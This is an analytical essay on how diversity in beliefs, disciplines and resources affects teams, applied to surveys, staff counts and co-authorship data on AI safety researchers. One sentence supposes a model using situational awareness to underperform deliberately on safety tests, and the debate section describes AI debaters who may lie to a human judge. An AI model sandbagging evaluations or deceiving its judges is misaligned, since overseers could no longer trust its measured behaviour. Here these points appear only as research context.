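Together, the two meta-analyses suggest why separation can harm a team with little visible effect on its performance. If differences in values and personality correlate at 0.14 with conflict, and relationship conflict correlates at −0.28 with performance, the path through conflict contributes about 0.14 × −0.28, or −0.04. A small benefit from another source would be enough to hide it. This calculation is rough, because the numbers come from different sets of studies and the conflict in the first set was not all relationship conflict. But it shows that Harrison and Klein could be right about how separation works and still be wrong to expect a large effect on performance.

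Task conflict, or arguing about the work, matters for variety because a team like Team V has to do it to benefit from its eight professions. On average, teams that reported more task conflict did slightly worse. A 2003 meta-analysis put the average correlation at −0.23, one from 2012 put it at −0.01, and Yuan and colleagues now put it at −0.09. The wide range in the table suggests that no single average will be much use to a manager.

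Disagreement about the work (task conflict) seems to do more harm when members also dislike each other (relationship conflict). Across samples, when the correlation between the two kinds of conflict was higher by 0.5, the correlation between task conflict and performance was lower by 0.20. This fits Harrison and Klein's conjecture that variety can turn into separation, though nobody in these studies traced such a change in a particular team.

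The correlation between task conflict and performance also varied with how researchers collected the data. It was 0.18 more negative when members rated their own team's performance, and 0.14 more negative when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time. Both differences are larger in size than the average effect of −0.09. A member who thinks the project is going badly may remember more arguments, so part of the apparent harm of task conflict may come from measuring it with questionnaires.

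### Status and inequality

Status conflict has the worst average of the four kinds, but this does not establish that disparity harms teams, because a struggle over rank is different from a difference in rank. In Team D, everyone may accept that the professor comes first. A team of eight equally eminent professors has no disparity in prestige but could still fight over who is in charge. If such teams are common, status conflict may be most frequent where disparity is low. The 15 samples cannot settle this, because they relate performance to status conflict and not to the distribution of rank.

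Direct field evidence on disparity is mixed. Wei and colleagues' average was zero, and Bloom and Michel described conflicting results on pay gaps. Wallrich and colleagues wanted to test whether diversity helps more when authority is widely shared within a team, but too few studies reported who could make decisions, so they used national scores for power distance instead. Power distance is how far people in a country accept unequal power. Diversity correlated more positively with performance where power distance was low. This is consistent with Harrison and Klein's conjecture that disparity keeps a team from using its variety, but countries differ in many other ways, and a national score is a poor guide to who speaks up in a particular meeting.

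*When Does Educational Level Diversity Foster Team Creativity?* (Guo, Gan and Wang, 2021) is one of the few field studies to discuss education as disparity. Guo and colleagues studied 90 teams in 36 Chinese organisations and asked team leaders to rate creativity. They argued that highly educated members may dominate while the others keep their ideas to themselves. Differences in education were more favourably linked to creativity when the team's tasks varied and when few people joined or left. They suggest that routine work entrenches a pecking order, whereas a new task makes members reconsider who can contribute.

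The data cannot distinguish this explanation from others. Guo and colleagues say they treat differences in education as both separation and disparity, but they explain the benefits by the exchange of information, which is the theory behind variety. They measured these differences with a single coefficient of variation, on a scale from 1 (high school or below) to 5 (doctorate). A team of four with levels 2, 2, 2 and 4, where one person stands above the rest, scores 0.35. A team with levels 2, 2, 4 and 4, split into two equal camps, scores 0.33. Because such different teams score almost the same, the study does not show whether varied tasks weaken a hierarchy, bring two camps together or give people more use for what they know.

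### Research groups in Colombia

Few of these studies concern scientists. *The mosaic of science* (2026) covers 3,575 Colombian research groups across six national assessments between 2013 and 2021. The science ministry ranks groups A1, A, B or C, or merely "recognised", according to their publications and other output, their collaborations and the researchers they train. The study uses this rank as a measure of prestige and compares it with each group's mix of disciplines.

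Its index of diversity multiplies three numbers: the share of all disciplines that the group includes, how evenly members divide among them, and the average distance between them. Two disciplines count as close if they often occur in the same groups. Stirling calls this distance "disparity", but the results concern something like variety, not unequal pay or power.

The typical B group was more diverse than the typical A1, A or C group, so diversity did not consistently rise with prestige. Higher-ranked groups tended to be more diverse in medicine and the humanities, but less diverse in the natural sciences, the social sciences, engineering and agriculture.

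Groups that mostly fell in rank had the lowest diversity. This is only a weak reason to warn specialised groups, because whether a group was rising, falling, steady or erratic accounted for less than 1% of the differences in diversity. The statistical test also treated nearly 13,000 yearly records as independent, although the same groups appeared repeatedly, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

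Group size also complicates the comparison. In 2021, the median A1 group had 11 members in most fields, while the median C group had four or five. A larger group can produce more papers and train more students, which helps its rank, and it also has room for more disciplines. The study suggests that diversity in large groups is partly a by-product of growth. It included only groups with at least three members and two disciplines, so it cannot show how single-discipline groups compare with the rest. A director would need that comparison before hiring a group's first researcher from another discipline.

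Rank may also be the wrong outcome for judging variety. The 2021 assessment's criteria did not mention interdisciplinarity, and a group that publishes steadily on familiar questions can rank highly. The study also cites Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that AI research teams with more diverse research interests were more innovative, although their social impact declined beyond a certain level of diversity.

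### Correlation and cause

Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Wallrich and colleagues note that most of their studies measured diversity and performance at the same time, and that some of the others left only a year or so between the two measurements. A successful company can afford to recruit from more places, so good performance may lead to diversity. A company with good managers may also both hire more widely and earn more, without either causing the other. Studies that follow changes within the same team over time would help, but Wallrich and colleagues found no reliable ones. Their few experimental results came mostly from artificial laboratory tasks and did not differ significantly from their other results.

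Schneider's theory predicts that people who disagree with their colleagues tend to leave. If this is right, the most divided teams will have broken up or become more uniform before researchers study them, and the divided teams that remain may be the ones that learned to cope. A field study could then find that separation does little harm because the teams that separation harmed most are no longer among the divided teams the study can observe.

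Wallrich and colleagues argue that the lack of substantial correlations is still informative, because a strong effect of diversity on performance should have produced one. This is persuasive against the claim that diversity in general makes teams much better or much worse, but less so for any one type of diversity. If people from other professions also bring opposing values, the benefit of variety could cancel the harm of separation. To detect either effect, researchers would have to measure both what members know and what they value in the same teams.

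## What surveys and records show about AI safety researchers

Nobody keeps a complete list of AI safety researchers, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. The evidence on their beliefs, training and standing comes from small surveys, counts of staff and papers, and reports by training programmes. Most of these sources describe the whole field or AI researchers in general, and hardly any describe individual teams.

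### Seven safety researchers among 111 experts

Differences in beliefs about catastrophic risk are a form of separation. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who work on AI, mostly authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, safety researchers disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (1.57), while academics (3.27) and people in industry (3.57) agreed slightly.

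The safety researchers' average is based on very few people. They made up 9.3% of respondents, and the published percentages for each career fit a total of 86 answers, so there were probably eight safety researchers. All nine of their averages are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, rounded), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, where Field ran the survey.

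Field published standard deviations for the whole sample but not for safety researchers. However, if seven people gave whole-number answers, only a limited range of standard deviations is possible for each average.

| Statement | Safety researchers' average | Smallest possible SD | Largest possible SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 0.49 | 1.40 |
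| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 0.49 | 1.84 |

The seven respondents must have nearly agreed about turning AIs off, because their average is so close to the end of the scale. Their average on whether future AIs will have goals could come from all seven answering 2 or 3, or from four answering 1 and three answering 4 or 5.

Field also describes two worldviews among the experts, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is that certain answers correlate. For example, people who think the risks are overstated also tend to think that future AIs will have no goals. But answers can correlate without people falling into separate camps. If eight people were evenly spaced along the scale for each question, in the same order, their answers would correlate perfectly.

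The standard deviations also give no sign of two extreme camps. The largest was 1.32, for turning off AIs. Answers spread evenly over the five options would give 1.41, and an even split between the two ends would give 2. There could still be milder camps, with most people near 2 or 4.

The gap in views between safety researchers and everyone else is weak evidence of how much safety researchers disagree with each other. People who think the risks are exaggerated have little reason to join the field, as Schneider's theory of attraction and selection would predict.

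*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports a larger survey from May 2021, answered by 44 of about 117 people contacted at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a response rate of 38%. They estimated the chance that humanity doing too little technical safety research will make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median was 20% and the average about 30%. For the same outcome caused by AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, the median was 30% and the average about 40%.

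The averages are so far above the medians that several people must have given very high estimates. Raising the average of 44 people from 20% to 30% takes a total of 440 percentage points, and nobody can contribute more than 80, so at least about six people must have been far above the median. The answers therefore weren't a tight cluster with a single outlier, but the high estimates could have either trailed off gradually or formed a second group. The answers are also more than five years old, and Field warns that AI's rapid progress can make surveys invalid within a few years.

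### Panels of AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

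The experts are not specifically safety researchers, and a median does not show how far apart their estimates are. But asking about slow and rapid progress separately avoids a common confusion. Suppose two colleagues both put the risk at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and consider no other speeds. One thinks rapid progress has an 80% chance, which makes the overall risk 8.4%. The other thinks it has a 20% chance, which makes the overall risk 3.6%. If a survey asked only about overall risk, they would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they disagree only about how fast it will improve.

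An earlier analysis of the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Only the disagreement counts as separation. Two experts who both think something could happen in 2030 or in 2060 are unsure when it will happen, but they don't disagree with each other.

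Questions that ask panellists to predict other people's judgements can also fail to measure what the panellists themselves believe. If a panel is evenly split and every member correctly predicts the split, their answers will be identical despite their disagreement. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error in how a question of this kind was presented, and the institute revised its report.

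Larger surveys cover AI researchers in general. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 of them to find out whether public debate about AI represents their views. In a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of AI authors gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Of those who were pessimistic on balance, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes, so sorting respondents into optimists and pessimists would make them look further apart than they were. Despite their size, these samples can't stand in for a sample of safety researchers.

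### Probabilities near zero

Only one of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects clearly has two camps, and its organisers created them by choosing 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant subjects, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" participants, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because of this selection, the gap does not show how common either view is.

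These numbers also show how much a group's average can limit its standard deviation when estimates must fall between 0% and 100%. A group that averages 20% can have a standard deviation of up to 40 percentage points, but a group that averages 0.12% can't exceed 3.5 percentage points. The second group will look united by this measure even if one member's estimate is a hundred times another's.

A researcher could measure differences in odds instead. Suppose half of one team puts the risk at 0.1% and half at 5%, while another team is split between 30% and 70%. In percentage points, the second team's standard deviation is about eight times as large (20 against 2.45). In odds, the first team is further apart, because its two halves differ by a factor of 53, compared with 5 for the second team.

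The choice between percentage points and odds depends on how people act on their estimates. Someone at 0.1% may think safety research is a waste of money, while someone at 5% may devote a career to it. People at 30% and 70% may want to do the same work. If so, odds are the better scale for predicting disagreements about what a team should do, though a survey would need to check this by asking people about their plans as well as their probabilities.

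### Views on which research to pursue

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports what about 125 researchers thought in 2024 about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They generally did not think current research was on track to solve it, or that existing work covered the plausible approaches well. They were good at predicting how promising the research community as a whole found each approach.

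This suggests fairly low separation on whether the field is on track. But people who agree that something is missing can still disagree about what it is, and they can know the average opinion of an approach without sharing it.

A 2026 survey, CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, comes closer to measuring disagreement on particular questions. A panel of 14 researchers used an 11-point scale to rate 14 statements, on topics including whether benchmarks keep their value as models get better at recognising tests. Calculating the standard deviation of such ratings for each statement could show whether a team agrees about benchmarks but disagrees about something else. However, 14 people are too few to represent the field, and CaML intended the survey mainly to start a discussion.

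The way a survey asks about research approaches also affects which type of diversity it can measure. If researchers rate how promising they find interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), their ratings can show separation. If each researcher instead names a favourite approach, the answers are categories, like the preferred pilots in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, and can be measured with an index of variety.

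### Occupations and research topics

There is even less published data on what safety researchers know. A good record of disciplines would list each person's training, but most sources count occupations or current research topics.

ARENA, a London programme that teaches machine learning skills for technical safety work, reported the backgrounds of its eighth cohort, which ran in May and June 2026. The cohort had 26 participants from about 570 applicants. Eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, eight were doctoral students and two were other full-time students. The rest were a software engineer, a cybersecurity practitioner and six people listed as "other".

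Blau's index for these six categories is 0.75. It falls to 0.43 if the only categories are people already in AI safety and everyone else. Dividing the doctoral students by field could raise the index, to 0.83 if all eight came from different fields. The cohort's fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, but ARENA did not publish how many people came from each, so the index of 0.75 measures variety in career routes rather than in knowledge. Seven of the 26 participants were women, but that doesn't show what anyone in the cohort knew or believed.

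The previous cohort, in January and February 2026, seems more varied, partly because ARENA sorted it into a longer list of categories. Blau's index is 0.82 across eight categories (whose counts add up to 30, although there were 29 participants). Moving the one data scientist and the one effective altruism field-builder, who have their own categories, to "other" makes the list match the later one and lowers the index to 0.80. The difference in lists therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the apparent fall from 0.82 to 0.75.

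Both ARENA cohorts also reflect the programme's purpose. It advertises mainly through AI safety channels and selects people for technical ability, especially in Python, so we can't infer from its participants what policy researchers studied or how varied a laboratory's senior staff are.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the broadest count, estimates that about 1,100 full-time staff worked on AI safety in 2025. It assigns 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations to categories such as interpretability, AI security, governance and advocacy. Its entries add up to 1,138 staff, 649 technical and 489 non-technical. Blau's index for these staff depends heavily on which categories an analyst merges.

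| Categories used for the same 1,138 staff | Number of categories | Blau's index | Percentage of the maximum for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and non-technical | 2 | 0.49 | 98% |
| All technical work together, non-technical work divided | 7 | 0.61 | 71% |
| All non-technical work together, technical work divided | 18 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Every category in the two lists | 23 | 0.87 | 91% |

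Someone can report 0.49 to make the field look uniform or 0.87 to make it look varied. Dividing by the maximum doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the coarsest division, with its two nearly equal halves, look the most diverse.

The categories are also uneven. About a third of the technical staff (220 people) are in "misc technical AI safety research", which includes adversarial robustness, jailbreaks and ways to supervise very capable systems. The analysis assigns each organisation's technical staff to a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's are under interpretability. It would therefore put a computer scientist and a philosopher at the same organisation in the same category, but might put two computer scientists at different organisations in different ones.

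*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* used an AI tool to find organisations and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Readers objected that the count leaves out many Chinese institutes, as well as academics who work on safety without using the label. The list counts 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned transformative AI. These errors could change every row of the table, because the missing people may work on different topics from the people counted.

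### Authors of safety and ethics papers

Publications give a much larger sample. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) set out to measure the divide between AI safety, which they associate with loss of control and existential risk, and AI ethics, which they associate with present harms such as bias. They selected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and labelled them by keyword. An author whose papers matched both sets of keywords counted as mixed.

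| Authors | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Blau's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,690 | 47% | 35% | 18% | 0.63 |
| The 4,564 with at least two papers | 27% | 22% | 51% | 0.62 |

The two groups of authors have almost the same Blau's index but very different compositions. Among those with at least two papers, the most common kind of author has worked on both subjects, compared with only about 9% of authors with a single paper. This is partly because each further paper gives an author another chance to match the other set of keywords.

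Roytburg and Miller's best-known figure, that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community, seems to leave out mixed authors. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations are with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations are with other ethics authors. For every 100 collaborations between the two communities, this implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, within one community, without counting any that involve mixed authors. The same calculation reproduces all four figures they give for the network without its best-connected authors.

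So the 83.1% figure covers only collaborations between people who write on just one of the subjects, and it omits the 2,328 authors most likely to connect the two. The remaining authors are still divided, since only about 51% of their collaborations would have stayed within one community if they had chosen co-authors at random.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the two communities depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. So most of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would be true even if the communities weren't divided.

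Co-authorship patterns are also weak evidence of separation in beliefs, since people can work apart because they attend different conferences or learned different methods. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that insular communities in research networks can't show whether the ideals behind the research conflict, and suggests testing for conflicts directly. For instance, making a model more aware of its situation might prevent some mistakes caused by incompetence but also help it underperform deliberately on safety tests. If so, two aims of alignment research would be in tension even if the researchers pursuing them were friends.

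### Degrees, citations and size

The surveys and programme reports don't give individual safety researchers' pay, grants or computing power, so they can't be used to measure disparity in any of these across the field with a Gini coefficient.

MATS, a research programme that pairs fellows with experienced mentors, advertises a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of compute for each fellow. If all fellows receive these amounts, the Gini coefficient among them is 0 for both, meaning there is no disparity in either. That calculation leaves out the mentors, who come from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In a team of one mentor and several fellows, the largest differences in pay and prestige are probably between the mentor and the fellows.

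MATS also advertises more than 17,000 citations for over 215 publications, and an h-index of 59, which means that 59 publications have at least 59 citations each and none of the others has more than 59. Taking the totals as exact, the other 156 publications can have at most 9,204 citations in total, so the top 59, about 27% of the publications, must have at least about 46% of the citations. Citations are therefore somewhat unequal among papers, but these figures don't show how unequal they are among people, because one person may have written several of the highly cited papers or many people may have written one each.

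In ARENA's eighth cohort, 12 of the 26 participants held or were working towards doctorates, eight master's degrees and six bachelor's degrees. In the seventh cohort, the counts were seven, 12 and nine. An older survey of MATS alumni found that 20% had a doctorate as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 40% a bachelor's.

Blau's index is 0.64 or 0.65 for all three groups, although the share of participants who had or were working towards a doctorate was 46% in the eighth ARENA cohort and 25% in the seventh. The index doesn't reflect this difference in seniority because its formula doesn't use the order of the degrees. Degrees may also be a poor measure of status here. In a team that studies language models, a well-known engineer with a bachelor's degree could have more influence than a new arrival with a doctorate in particle physics.

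The field's growth gives a rough idea of how long people have worked in it. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there were about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If both estimates are right, at most 36% of the 2025 staff could have been working full-time in the field in 2022. As with tenure in any organisation, a small group of veterans among many newcomers could mean disparity, variety or separation, and a head count isn't enough to tell which.

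Across the 70 technical entries in the same analysis, the Gini coefficient for staff numbers is 0.49. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest, with 50 people, while five entries have one person each. The coefficient measures how unevenly the field's staff are spread across organisations. It does not measure disparity among researchers, since someone who works at a large institute does not control its 50 positions.

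Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. A small safety team may have little power within its company, but its share of staff doesn't measure that power or show whether the team's members are equals.

### From the field to a team

Even a perfect survey of the field would not measure the diversity within its teams. Suppose half of 80 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the other half put it at 50%. The standard deviation across the field is 20 percentage points. If they form ten teams of eight whose members all agree, every team has zero separation. If each team instead has four people from each side, its standard deviation is 20 points. The survey results would be identical in both cases, but Harrison and Klein would expect harmony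 in the first and conflict in the second.

Knowledge can be sorted in the same way. A field with ten equally common disciplines could consist of ten teams with one discipline each. The field would then have high variety even though there was no variety within any team.

The ARENA cohort is closer to a working group, but its participants did much of their work in pairs. In the eighth cohort, 78% of all possible pairs would have combined different occupational categories. The share among actual pairs could be higher or lower, because ARENA's algorithm uses daily feedback to match people with those they work best with. If participants work best with people like themselves, the pairs will be less varied than the cohort. ARENA has not published the pairings, so outsiders can't check.

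## Claims about diversifying AI safety, examined by type

Several writers want AI safety to include more disciplines, more opinions or more people who study AI's present harms. Each writer promises a benefit from diversifying some attribute, such as researchers' training or their beliefs about risk. The benefit doesn't always come from the type of diversity the attribute suggests.

### People who know other things

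Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, make the clearest case for variety. They point out that many ways of training AI to do what people want depend on human judgement. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. This works only if honest arguments tend to win, which depends partly on how people reason. Irving and Askell think that studying this takes more than a background in machine learning. They propose experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge, and ask psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to help design them.

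Their own informal trials had two problems that someone who designs experiments for a living might have foreseen. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the one pixel that each debater chose to reveal. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could ruin the test by giving each debater 15 seconds to list details of the picture, because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed and an AI might not. In another trial, on a computer science question, a layperson who was present for the whole debate believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed.

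The argument is for diversity of discipline, which is a form of variety. The claimed benefit is knowledge that the existing researchers lack, which is the kind of benefit variety can provide. It depends mostly on what Dawson calls range, since a team's first expert in experiments adds much more than its fifth. The argument doesn't require the newcomers to doubt that AI is dangerous. One part of it is out of date, because people had to stand in for the AI debaters only while language models were too weak to debate. The judges are still human, so they still need to be studied.

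In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, to learn why studies with human participants are still uncommon. Survey respondents in technical, sociotechnical and governance work all valued these studies more highly than their current practice would suggest. Lack of time was the largest barrier, followed by lack of funding and participants. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI.

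A laboratory that hires a psychologist but won't pay for participants would therefore score higher on an index of variety and still run few experiments. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include human participants for show in studies too poorly designed to answer their question.

### People who doubt the danger

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to defining AI safety by its concern with existential risk. They reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data that can make a system fail. Only some papers in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that the narrow definition excludes people who work on safety for other reasons and makes those who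 reject predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures too.

The strongest version of this argument is that if the field attracts only people who think catastrophe is likely, it loses the knowledge and skills of everyone else. An engineer, for example, can make a system robust to bad data without having any opinion about human extinction. On this argument, accepting more separation in beliefs would bring more variety in knowledge. This seems persuasive for the field as a whole, although Harrison and Klein would expect some friction in any team that mixed believers and doubters.

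The promised benefits are more people involved, more funding, and fresh perspectives on existential risk. More funding doesn't depend on any type of diversity, since a large coalition that agreed about everything could also raise money. Fresh perspectives are a benefit of variety, but differences in people's stance on existential risk are a form of separation. A doubter who has read the same papers as everyone else and finds them unconvincing may have little new to contribute.

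The review's search terms, which included "safe", "robust" and "align", also made the field look wider. People were already studying noisy data. Calling their work AI safety increases the field's apparent variety, but it doesn't change any team unless it also leads people to work together.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would also widen the field by topic. They think people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. This is mainly a rule about treating topics fairly, and a committee whose members were all alike could follow it.

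There is also a case for staying narrow. Transformer suggests that when researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions, they shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. People with an unusual starting assumption may get more done among colleagues who don't repeatedly ask them to defend it. That would be a benefit of low separation, but it would carry the risk that nobody notices when the assumption is wrong.

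One response is to rely on outsiders to notice problems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who described a close-knit community with its own jargon and warned that it could become a monoculture. To address this, the paper proposes a code of conduct under which researchers document and share their work so that people outside the community can check and challenge it. This could bring in criticism without changing any team's membership, as long as outsiders have time to read the work and insiders have a reason to answer.

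### Safety and ethics researchers together

Roytburg and Miller want AI safety and AI ethics researchers to combine their methods. Interpretability tools from safety could help ethics researchers audit a model for bias, and ethics researchers know how to involve the public in deciding which values a system should follow. This is a claim about variety, and the benefit fits that type because it comes from combining different kinds of expertise.

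But Roytburg and Miller also trace the divide to differences in values. Some critics of AI safety argue that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI already harms. Engineers can find calls for justice too vague to build into a model. These are opposing positions, so bringing the two sides together would increase separation as well as variety.

Roytburg and Miller recommend conference tracks and workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together. If the technical researchers all hold one view of what matters and the social scientists all hold the other, a faultline will divide each paper's authors. Organisers could reduce this risk by matching people who use different methods but already agree that a particular project is worth doing. Such people seem to exist, since one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees thought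 the two communities had the same goals.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), also by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, is more explicit about disagreement. It describes four ways the two sides can treat each other: trying to discredit each other, refusing to engage, working separately while referring politely to the other side, and "critical bridging". Critical bridging means mapping where the sides differ and looking for joint projects, while leaving some disagreements unresolved. It is meant to gain the benefits of variety without assuming that separation will disappear. Contact alone may not be enough. Some of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had attended a 2026 conference meant to connect the two communities, and one of them said the bridging "didn't quite work this year".

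### One vacancy and three candidates

Somebody who accepts these arguments still has to decide whom to hire. A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute criticised the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce for seeking knowledge from technical experts. Suppose the head of a safety team reads the post and decides the next hire should make the team more diverse.

The team has eight members. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how dangerous they think advanced AI is, six are at 8 and two are at 6. Six trained in machine learning and two in mathematics. One has 6,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of the chips that train AI models) and the other seven have 2,000 each. There are three candidates:

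- an economist who is at 8 on the scale and would get 2,000 GPU-hours
- a machine learning researcher who is sceptical of the danger, at 1, and would get 2,000
- a senior machine learning researcher who is at 8 and would get 6,000.

| Team | Separation in beliefs (SD) | Variety in discipline (Blau's index) | Disparity in computing power (CV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 0.87 | 0.375 | 0.53 |
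| With the economist | 0.83 | **0.49** | 0.51 |
| With the sceptic | **2.20** | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| With the senior researcher | 0.83 | 0.35 | **0.58** |

Each candidate raises one index and lowers the other two. The head of the team could defend any of the three as the diverse choice, and a critic could show that the same choice made the team less diverse on the other two indices.

The pattern depends on each hire's position on the scale and GPU-hours. An economist at 1 on the scale would raise separation to 2.20 and variety to 0.49. An economist at 8 with no GPU-hours would raise variety to 0.49 and disparity to 0.66. But GPU-hours may be the wrong resource to count for an economist, who might prefer money to pay participants.

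### From new disciplines to dissent

The economist in the example would not challenge this team's view of the danger, although people sometimes expect researchers from other disciplines to challenge a field's assumptions. The economist is at 8, as six members already are, so the standard deviation of beliefs falls when the economist joins.

Bo and colleagues' survey suggests that this is realistic. They asked researchers to rate how likely, severe and imminent four risks were, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills. Governance researchers thought the risks more imminent than technical and sociotechnical researchers did, but the disciplines otherwise largely agreed on how serious the risks were.

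The sample limits this finding. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference for people interested in both safety and ethics, which probably attracts few people who dismiss either. The three disciplines they compared had only 25 to 32 respondents each, so the survey could have missed moderate differences between them.

Discipline did predict disagreement about methods. For serious risks that are already present, sociotechnical researchers rated studies with people 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated tests. Technical researchers had the same preference, but it was 0.32 points weaker. Hiring across disciplines may therefore lead a team to disagree about what counts as good evidence without changing its view of the danger.

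Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that social diversity, in which they include disciplinary background, is neither necessary nor sufficient for disagreement. In the hiring example, the economist brings a new discipline but agrees with the team, while the sceptic disagrees with the team despite sharing its discipline.

They do describe an indirect benefit of mixing backgrounds. People in a socially diverse group expect their colleagues to see things differently, so they prepare more carefully and share more information. People in a uniform group tend to overestimate how much everyone already knows. If this holds for disciplines, the economist could improve the team's discussions without disagreeing with anyone. That would be a benefit of variety and would not show that the team had found a critic.

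### From dissent to better decisions

Suppose the team hires the sceptic instead. Whether its decisions improve depends partly on how it makes them. If it averages its members' estimates, the sceptic moves the average from 7.5 to 6.8, which is an improvement only if the right answer is below about 7.1. If the team votes, the sceptic loses by eight to one and the decision stays the same.

Fazelpour and Fleisher see different benefits in dissent. Disagreement makes people give reasons, as it did among the students who chose a pilot. It also makes each side look harder for support for its own position and for faults in the other's. Disagreement from an informed colleague is also a reason to be less confident.

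The argument is mainly about work such as labelling data and red-teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. In one example, an evaluator sees that a model's answer could reveal private information because she knows of other data that someone could combine with it, but her colleagues miss this. Her warning looks like an error if each evaluator works alone and the majority decides, but if she can explain it, the others can check whether she is right.

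The evaluator is useful because of what she knows, so the benefit comes from variety, although her colleagues first notice a difference of opinion. The sceptic in the hiring example trained in the same field as most of the team. They may have noticed a flaw in a standard argument or may just be more optimistic by temperament, and a rating of 1 doesn't distinguish the two. The team's head could find out by asking each candidate to write down the best argument against one of the team's current projects.

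The experiments on group decisions support the inference only for teams whose members share a mistake. A team can't tell on its own whether its members do, which is a reason to invite dissent on decisions that would be hard to reverse. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that dissent needs suitable conditions, including a culture in which people of any rank can speak and be heard.

### From more kinds of people to shared influence

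That last condition is easy to mistake for a result. A newcomer can add knowledge or dissent and still have no say over what the team does.

In the table, disparity in GPU-hours falls from 0.53 to 0.51 when the economist or the sceptic joins, but only because the team has one more person at the lower level. No one has given up any GPU-hours, and the best-resourced member still has three times as many as anyone else. The team would have to reallocate GPU-hours to share them more equally. GPU-hours are also only a rough guide to influence, because someone who uses no computing power may have the right to choose the next project.

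Bo and colleagues' interviews suggest how researchers can join a field and remain marginal. A governance researcher said of a conference meant for both communities that "the safety groups have money and presence". One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmark scores, planned to slip work on AI's social effects into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Another researcher avoided studies with people partly for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as women's work. Three people can't show how common such experiences are, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested than most in studies of this kind. But a count of disciplines would include all three researchers without recording any of these problems.

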